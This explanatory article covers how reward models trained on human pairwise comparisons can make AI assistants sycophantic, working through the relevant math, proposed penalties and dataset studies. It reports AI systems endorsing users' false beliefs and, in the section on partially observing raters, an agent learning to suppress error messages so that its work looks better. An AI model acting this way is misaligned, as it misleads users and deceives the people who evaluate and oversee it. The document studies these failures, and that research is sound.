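# Sycophancy from pairwise preference training of reward models

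## How pairwise comparisons train a reward model, and what counts as sycophancy

Developers usually train AI assistants partly on human choices, in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score, and then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Since at least 2021, researchers have suspected that this procedure encourages sycophancy, which roughly means agreeing with users who are wrong. They disagree about how strongly the evidence supports this, partly because they define sycophancy differently.

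Suppose a user writes that a pot of cooked rice sat on the counter overnight but will be fine because reheating kills anything harmful. This is wrong, because heat kills most of the bacteria but doesn't destroy a toxin that some of them leave in the rice. The assistant produces two answers. Answer A agrees with the user and recommends heating the rice all the way through. Answer B explains the toxin and recommends throwing the rice away. A rater, a person who judges answers to produce training data, then chooses one. A rater who knows about the toxin will pick B, but one who doesn't may well pick A, which is friendly, practical and right about the bacteria.

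Researchers call this kind of judgment a pairwise comparison. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls the comparison a mixed pair when one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it, as here.

### The training pipeline

The rater's choice is a middle step in a longer process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT.

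GPT-3 had already gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can reproduce many facts, but it only continues text, so it might follow a question about rice with another question about rice. OpenAI's next step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the company trained the model to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

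OpenAI trained the reward model on the comparisons. It took the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and answer together. In the last step, the policy (the language model that writes the answers) responded to 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy toward responses with higher scores. A penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model it started from, because a reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble those it was trained on. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

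Training recipes have become more complex since then. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, whose makers train nine or more specialist models and then combine their skills in one. Much reinforcement learning now uses rewards that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a math problem. Many recipes still use preference data as well. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. The rice question also has a right answer, but no program can check it the way it checks arithmetic, so training on questions like it tends to rely on preference data.

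### From choices to scores

To turn clicks into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has some underlying strength and that raters' choices are noisy readings of it. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The probability that a rater picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

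When the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises above the other's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

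Training works backward from the choices to the scores. For each comparison, let d be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

averaged over all the comparisons in the data. When the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, the loss is close to zero and that comparison changes little. When the rejected answer scores higher, the loss is large, and training pushes the two scores toward the order the rater gave.

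If answer A scores 0.4 higher than answer B, the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. If 60 raters in 100 pick A and 40 pick B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the matching score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Training would settle at this gap because it minimizes the average loss over those hundred votes. The loss is 0.693 when the two answers score equally and 0.673 at a gap of 0.405. At a gap of 3 it rises to about 1.25, because the formula then gives A a 95% chance and each of the 40 votes for B adds a large loss.

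So a well-fitted reward model reproduces the split among raters, and some evidence suggests that real ones come close. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, compared predicted win rates with actual ones. Predictions from reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the actual rates very well, but less well among high-scoring answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

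Two other methods use the same data without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less so. The policy's implied reward for an answer is β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), where β is a constant, π is the probability under the policy in training and π₀ is the probability under the model it started from. DPO uses this implied reward in place of r in the Bradley-Terry loss, so a bias among the raters can reach the policy this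 way too.

Optimization can enlarge a bias in the reward model's scores. If A and B were the only candidates, Best-of-N would return A every time, even though 40 of 100 raters preferred B. Shapira and colleagues prove when optimization has this effect.

### What one click leaves out

The comparison data doesn't record why a rater chose answer A. The rater may have believed it, liked its tone, or found a recipe more useful than a warning. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The lower overall agreement is what one would expect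 if people weigh the two qualities differently when combining them into one choice, although figures from a single project are only a rough indication.

Pairwise comparisons also lose the strength of each preference. A 60:40 split shows how often raters chose A, but it would look the same whether the 40 who chose B slightly preferred it or thought that A could put someone in hospital. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they felt, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta tried using preference strength in training Llama 2, by training for a wider score gap where the preference was stronger, but removed this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to Lambert. This loss may be tolerable for most purposes, but it seems more serious where one answer could hurt someone, because an informed rater's alarm counts no more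 than another rater's mild preference.

The click also doesn't show whether the rater could have checked the facts. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A dead link is about the easiest falsehood to catch. The mistake about the toxin in the rice is harder to catch because nothing in answer A looks wrong to someone who shares the user's belief.

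Agreement between people gives some sense of how noisy the comparisons are. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. People may disagree because some of them don't know which response is better or because they have different, reasonable tastes, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats both kinds of vote the same way.

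### What counts as sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term "sycophancy" in AI research to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, which described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, and to Perez and colleagues (2022), who used it for language models that repeat back a user's preferred answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) defined sycophancy as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, and this definition has become popular. Researchers still use the term loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Lim and Lee, who replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of one paper.

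*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most useful definition for judging training data. It treats sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. Agreeing with a user who is right is warranted agreement, not sycophancy. The reply that the rice will be fine when heated through is sycophantic in the original case, but it would be correct and helpful if the user had put the rice in the fridge within the hour and wanted to eat it the next day.

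Measuring sycophancy requires first deciding whether the user was right, so counting agreement alone is not enough. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method, a language model labels the user's claim with one of seven verdicts, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable, and sorts the assistant's response into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They record a failure only when the response should have challenged the user's claim but did not. They treat strongly challenging a valid claim as a different mistake, called inappropriate pushback. The distinction matters for reward models because when users are often right, raters will often, and properly, choose answers that agree with them.

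Sycophancy is also different from ignorance. An assistant that never learned the fact about the toxin will give everyone the wrong advice, whatever they believe, and Shapira and colleagues set such competence failures aside. Researchers usually tell the two apart by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues added a line in which the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, then measured how far accuracy fell compared with the same questions without that line.

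Even with these distinctions, studies measure different behaviors. Agreement with a false claim is the easiest to score because the claim can be checked. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses arithmetic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, the assistant should answer 6, and answering 5 counts as sycophantic agreement.

Sycophancy can also involve validating a person's conduct or self-image. A user might serve the rice to friends, keep quiet when two of them fall ill, and then ask whether that was understandable. An assistant that only reassures the user has said nothing false, but most people would think it should have been more candid. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) covers such cases by defining sycophancy by its harm to independent judgment, without requiring a factual error, and by extending the definition to a user's preferences and self-concept. Warmth and empathy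 alone do not count as sycophancy. But somebody has to judge how candid the assistant should have been, and reasonable judges will differ. Results about one sycophantic behavior also may not apply to another, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* argues that sycophantic agreement and flattering praise are not a single behavior.

Overconfidence means sounding surer than the evidence allows. It does not depend on the user's views, so it can appear when the user has offered no opinion, or even when the assistant is correcting the user. An assistant that tells the user that a spoonful of the rice will certainly cause food poisoning has contradicted the user and overstated the risk. Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. Calibrated answers often need a hedge, meaning wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". A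 rater who cannot check the facts may mistake a hedge for ignorance and choose the more assured answer.

In one comparison from Bai and colleagues, a user asked for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One answer apologized for not knowing and suggested Google. The other described the Electoral College fluently but gave wrong figures, such as a total of 270 electors, when there are 538. The reward models scored the fluent answer far higher. This was the worst of three comparisons that the largest reward model got badly wrong, and all three paired an admission of ignorance with a polished but misleading answer. The case shows that overconfidence can earn a high score even when the user has expressed no opinion, but it does not isolate confidence as the cause. Saying "I don't know" is also unhelpful, and raters were instructed to pick the more helpful answer. Anthropic's researchers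 had also written the misleading answer by hand, whereas the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

The rice problem is a risk question, meaning that a good answer depends on how likely and how serious a harm is. Questions about health, money or safety are often of this kind. An answer can mislead by endorsing a false belief about the danger or by stating the odds with more certainty than anyone has.

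## The mathematics of how a rater bias becomes an agreeable model

If 60 raters in 100 prefer the answer that calls the rice safe, an assistant trained on their choices can call it safe 88% of the time, under a formula that Shapira and colleagues derive. The rate depends on how strongly the developer optimizes against the reward model. Optimization doesn't always amplify the raters' preference, because agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than corrections. The analysis starts with the effect of optimization on a given reward model, then traces the scores back to the raters' choices.

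### What optimization does to a fixed reward

Take a single prompt in which the user states a false belief. Write r(y) for the reward model's score for an answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the base policy, meaning the model before this stage of training, writes that answer. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a constant β. A larger β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimization. (The β in the DPO formula is the reciprocal of this one.)

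The best policy has an exact form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

Now let A(y) be 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The trained policy's agreement rate is the base policy's average of A · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own agreement rate leaves

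change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's answers. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers carry larger weights, on average, than corrections. Nothing in the derivation is special to agreement, and the same formula covers hedging or length if A measures those instead. Over a whole set of prompts, agreement rises when the average of these changes is positive, so large rises on a few prompts can outweigh small falls on many.

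Splitting the answers into two groups makes the formula easier to use. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the corrections. Then

new agreement rate = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.405 above every correction, the gap that matches a 60:40 split. The multiplier is then e^(0.405β), or 1.5^β.

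| β | Agreement if the base policy agrees half the time | Agreement if the base policy agrees once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 98% | 5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 77% |

At β = 1, the policy happens to choose agreement as often as the raters did. Beyond that, it chooses it more often than they did, even though their preferences have not changed and the reward model matches them perfectly.

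The right-hand column is for a model that is already sure of the fact and almost always corrects the user. Its rate of agreement barely changes at first, because the change also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, and p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model gives hardly any agreeing answers for training to favour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confident knowledge effectively removes the amplification. That seems right for moderate optimization, but the odds of agreement still grow by the same factor as for an unsure model, so strong enough optimization will still make the model agree. Their calculations use values of β from 1 to 100, though β is meaningful only relative to the scale of a particular reward model's scores.

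When β is small, e^(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap)

where the reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Under weak optimization, then, the sign of the reward gap settles the direction. With a gap of 0.405 and a base policy that agrees half the time, β = 0.1 raises agreement by about one percentage point.

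This shortcut can fail as β grows, because exponential weighting favours the few answers with the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0, corrections average 0.5, so the reward gap favours agreement. At β = 0.1, a policy that started at 50% agreement agrees 51% of the time. At β = 1, the high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight, and agreement drops to about 15%.

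Best-of-N has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. Then

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

The main difference is that U depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections. A base policy that agrees half the time then produces 94% agreement, whether the score gap is 0.405 or 0.004. In practice the scores overlap, which weakens the effect. The Best-of-N formula is also exact, whereas the RLHF formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches.

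### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimization can't create a tilt in the scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the tilt can only come from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. A comparison between two agreeing answers affects the difference between their scores but gives no information about how either compares with a correction.

Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on a prompt as the average of the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over all mixed pairs that the base policy could produce, where P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons are unlimited, the fitted score difference in every pair equals that pair's log-odds. The reward gap, which is the average score difference between the groups, therefore equals the mixed-pair bias.

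A uniform 60:40 preference for agreement gives a bias of 0.405, as in the table above. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar split, 59:41 in favour of the more agreeable answer, among pairs that differed in agreeableness in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF comparisons, although in many of those pairs the user was right.

The average log-odds can have a different sign from the overall preference. Suppose that nine agreeing answers in ten tell the user to heat the rice through, while the tenth adds that it will keep on the counter for another day. Raters pick each of the nine over a correction 60% of the time, but pick the tenth only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs overall. The average log-odds, however, is

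0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) ≈ −0.09

so the reward gap favours correction. One very lopsided loss outweighs nine mild wins, because a 1% chance of winning implies a far larger score difference than a 60% chance does.

Under the two-group formula, if the starting policy agrees half the time, agreement falls only when β is below about 0.1, and then by only a fraction of a percentage point. At higher β it rises, reaching 87% at β = 5. This is because the policy quickly learns to avoid the reckless tenth answer, and the remaining agreeing answers get higher reward than corrections.

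The same overall win rate and reward gap could also arise if one correction in ten beats agreeing answers 99% of the time while the other nine lose to them 60:40. Agreement would then fall to about 9% at β = 1 and almost vanish at β = 5. The result of strong optimization depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers in each group, so a developer can't predict it from only the average scores or only how often agreeing answers win.

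Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because an agreeing answer feels more supportive or saves the user's face, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when people rate answers to their own prompts.

### When no set of scores fits the raters

The exact match between the raters' bias and the reward gap depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. When it is wrong, Shapira and colleagues can prove only a lower bound:

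reward gap ≥ bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and every probability on those pairs lies between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, a bias of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With δ = 0.01, the error must be below 0.4 points. The gap may well be positive when the error is larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

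The gap in fitted scores can have the opposite sign from the raters' bias. In one counterexample, there are two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The mixed-pair bias is 0.316 in favour of agreement, mostly because raters prefer b to d so strongly, yet the best-fitting scores give a gap of −0.066.

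Cycles and other poor fits can arise when raters differ in their knowledge or priorities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data doesn't record these differences, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this result holds in the limit of infinite comparisons, with a completely flexible reward model.

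In the counterexample, answer c has the highest win rate against a random draw from the four, at 54%, followed by b at 51% and then a and d at 43% each, and the fitted scores fall in the same order. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers it is compared with. An agreeing answer can move up the ranking by beating badly written alternatives, even if raters slightly prefer a good correction when they see the two side by side.

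### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The same formulas suggest a remedy. Shapira and colleagues require that training should not make the policy agree with a false belief more often than the base policy did. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. It turns out to be the policy that comes from training on a corrected reward:

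r(y) − λ·A(y)

The size of the penalty follows from the two-group formula. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at the base rate when the two groups have equal average weights, so that e^(−βλ)·m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if the formula comes out negative, since no correction is then necessary. In the uniform 60:40 case, λ is 0.405 at every β, which simply removes the gap. In the example with the reckless tenth answer, it is 0.38 at β = 5, even though the average gap already favours correction.

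The penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer, so training can still improve answers among those that agree and among the rest, for instance by making corrections clearer. But the penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so if the base policy endorsed the user's mistake half the time, the corrected policy does too.

It also needs a reliable agreement detector. People often imply a belief without stating it, and the detector has to tell a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. The policy can exploit any systematic error in the detector, because training rewards answers that agree without setting it off. The formula applies the penalty only when the user's belief is false, so the developer must also know whether the belief is true. Penalizing all agreement would discourage warranted agreement too. Computing λ for each prompt takes a lot of compute, and the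 results may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all false-belief prompts.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a penalty of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activations, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. They chose the multiple by a rule of thumb, so that on average the penalty varied three-quarters as much between answers as the original reward did.

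They tested feedback on 300 poems. The user said that they really liked or really disliked the poem, and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback given when the user stated no opinion. The difference between the two cases measures how much the assistant follows the user's taste. With Best-of-N up to 32, selecting on the original reward widened this difference, while selecting on the penalized reward narrowed it.

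So a penalty can counteract a reward model that otherwise encourages sycophancy. The experiment doesn't show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. That is the theorem's practical appeal, and Shapira and colleagues leave testing it for future work. Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle. The method requires access to the reward model's activations, which outsiders don't have for many leading systems.

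### Testing the prediction on public reward models

The theory gives the conditions for amplification but not how often they hold. To find out, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user asks whether the assistant is sure of its first answer.

They generated 128 answers for each prompt, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. For example, when a user suggested that muscle turns into fat without exercise, one answer agreed and another explained that it can't. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

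The reward gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's answer. So the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which is evidence against the idea that they reward agreement uniformly. But a third of prompts is still a lot, given that the questions had established correct answers.

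The next experiment sorted prompts by the sign of the gap and applied Best-of-N to a different language model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative. Some of this is almost automatic, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on deliberately one-sided answers carries over to answers another model writes without being told which side to take. High-scoring outliers did not usually reverse the direction of the effect.

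Shapira and colleagues also compared a supervised model with a public RLHF-trained version of it and found the RLHF version more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the two models differ by an entire training run.

The main doubt about the 30–40% figure is that it may reflect style rather than agreement. Answers written under an instruction to support the user may be more encouraging, more assertive or less hedged, and reward models may give higher scores for those qualities whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

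### How far the idealizations matter

The theorems about rater bias assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every answer any score, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat agreement as either present or absent. In practice, reward models learn from a limited sample of comparisons, and policies can exploit scoring errors unrelated to what raters wanted.

The most important assumption may be that each prompt's scores are independent of the scores for other prompts. This assumption justifies looking only at mixed pairs. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can learn a tendency from comparisons that appear unrelated to it.

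Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found what looks like a case of this. They used a language model to judge every pair in the published DPO data of OLMo 3, an open model, for agreement. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a true premise. Training increased the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected from 12% to 32%, even though, based on these preference rates, it should have made the model less sycophantic.

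They attribute this to where the answers came from. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and training seems to have passed on this trait through answers that don't display it. The finding means that a developer can't rule out amplification by checking only the mixed pairs. It doesn't refute the theorems, which concern a different setting. Also, human raters didn't label these pairs, and giving in to an objection is not quite the same as endorsing a premise.

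It also suggests that a penalty on agreeing answers might not address the source of the problem. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of transfer in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Methods that changed only the data or the loss failed. They reduced sycophancy by penalizing how much the model's preference between two answers depended on an internal representation of sycophancy, without changing the preference data.

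### Raters who see only part of what matters

So far we have assumed that raters favor agreement. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows how training can go wrong even without this bias, when raters want the right things but can't see everything that determines how good an answer is.

In this model, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares the two options by their expected value under that belief. The rater's choices otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF does not account for the information the rater is missing, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater and trains the policy to maximize that.

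In one example, a software agent installs two packages while the rater reads only a log. The second installation may fail, and the agent can suppress the error message. A rater who sees no message might suspect a hidden failure or assume the agent never attempted the second package. If the rater is not suspicious enough, hiding the error scores better than showing it, and the agent learns to hide errors.

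Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind take at least one of two forms. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and it makes the rater overestimate it by more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting past work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

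The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, apparent value equals true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If training settles on a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, then its average overestimate must be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate smaller, or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The argument also extends to DPO.

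The theory suggests that a chatbot may learn to give answers that merely look good. A rater who can't check the claim about reheated rice has to judge it by what is visible, so removing a hedge can make the answer look better without making it more accurate. Long explanations added mainly to reassure the rater would be a form of overjustification. Sycophancy can arise in the same way when the rater shares the user's mistake, because a true correction then looks like an error. In that case the two theories combine, with missing information producing the tilt in mixed pairs and optimization amplifying it.

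A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, so the problem comes from missing information combined with mistaken beliefs about what is missing. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning procedure, and in simulations this recovered the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. But the method requires knowing what each rater believes, and even then, the rater's choices are sometimes consistent with several incompatible goals.

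*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) derives sycophancy from how users check answers, without any reward for agreement. It considers a company that wants to hide that its model is less reliable on some topic than advertised. A highly reliable source can depart further from what people already think, so the company's best strategy is to exaggerate, even if users check every answer. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does better to shade some answers towards what the user already believes. This is a theory of a company's incentives, with no data from trained models. It would be relevant to preference training if raters also check mainly the answers that surprise them, since they would then be most likely to miss mistakes that fit their beliefs.

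## What human preference datasets reward

The claim that people's choices teach models to agree with users rests largely on a 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues. Cotra and Perez had already suspected that human judgments cause sycophancy. Sharma's team looked for evidence in HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), the comparisons that Anthropic published with its early assistant. In the helpfulness part of this dataset, crowdworkers played the role of a user and picked the more helpful of two responses.

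Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 of these pairs at random and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features. It judged, for example, which response was more truthful, more empathetic or more "authoritative and assertive", with the option of calling them similar. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these labels with a logistic regression:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

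Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are similar. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score gap now written as a weighted sum of named features. The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero, and as likely to be negative as positive, then revised that assumption using the data.

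The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices on held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicts about 72%, so the features capture much of what is predictable about these choices. No single feature had a large effect, though: with everything else equal, having more of one raised a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to at most 56%.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. When Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or dropped individual features, the ranking shifted, and in some versions authoritativeness predicted choices better than agreement did. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative responses as confident or forceful and possibly lacking nuance, so this is some evidence that raters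 also reward assured answers.

These weights are weaker evidence about sycophancy than they might seem. In a mixed pair whose answers differ only in agreement and truthfulness, the weight on agreement favors the agreeing answer and the weight on truthfulness favors the correction. Neither weight is above about 0.24, the log-odds of 56%, so the regression gives the agreeing answer a 44% to 56% chance of being preferred. Raters with these weights don't strongly prefer flattery, but they don't reliably reward corrections either.

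The agreement feature also includes more than sycophancy. GPT-4 labeled which response better matched what the user believed or wanted, regardless of whether the user was right, so a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian would count as a match. The regression gives agreement a single weight, which doesn't separate sycophancy from warranted agreement.

### Judging the claim before the response

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, tried to separate the two in October 2026, using their grader, which judges the user's claim before it judges the response. For example, it labels "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" unsupported, and "remote work is more productive" contested. It labels "My boss yelled at me today" unverifiable and doesn't require the assistant to dispute it without a reason. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement.

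Its seven response types also form a scale, the agreeability score, which runs from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. A response can score high without saying the user is right, for example by drafting a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications. A separate yes-or-no flag marks inappropriate agreement.

To check the flag, three of the researchers labeled 299 responses, discussed their disagreements, and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275, or 92%. In the other 24 cases, it flagged a response that most of the humans considered acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. It did about as well on 99 other examples labeled by five experts, matching 92.9%. These are good results, although the discussions will have removed some of the disagreement that independent labelers would show. Both checks also test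 the flag more directly than they test the seven-step score, on which the study's main results depend.

### Three datasets, three margins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other collections. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare language models. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), users type their own prompts and see responses from two randomly assigned, anonymous models. They can vote for either, declare a tie, call both bad or skip voting. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's creators announced the release of 100,000 votes.

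Community Alignment is a newer dataset designed to study how people's values differ. Annotators in five countries chose the best of four responses. Three of the Meta study's authors also helped create it.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into three pairs, matching the chosen response with each of the others. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, less agreeable, or equally agreeable. The margin is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share, in percentage points.

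| Dataset | Pairs | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these margins weak and conclude that they undermine the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. But the margins are small partly because many pairs are tied on agreeability. Among pairs that differ, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A preference of 59% can matter a great deal after training, because strong optimization can turn a 60:40 preference into almost constant agreement. Whether it produces sycophancy depends on how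 annotators choose when the user is wrong.

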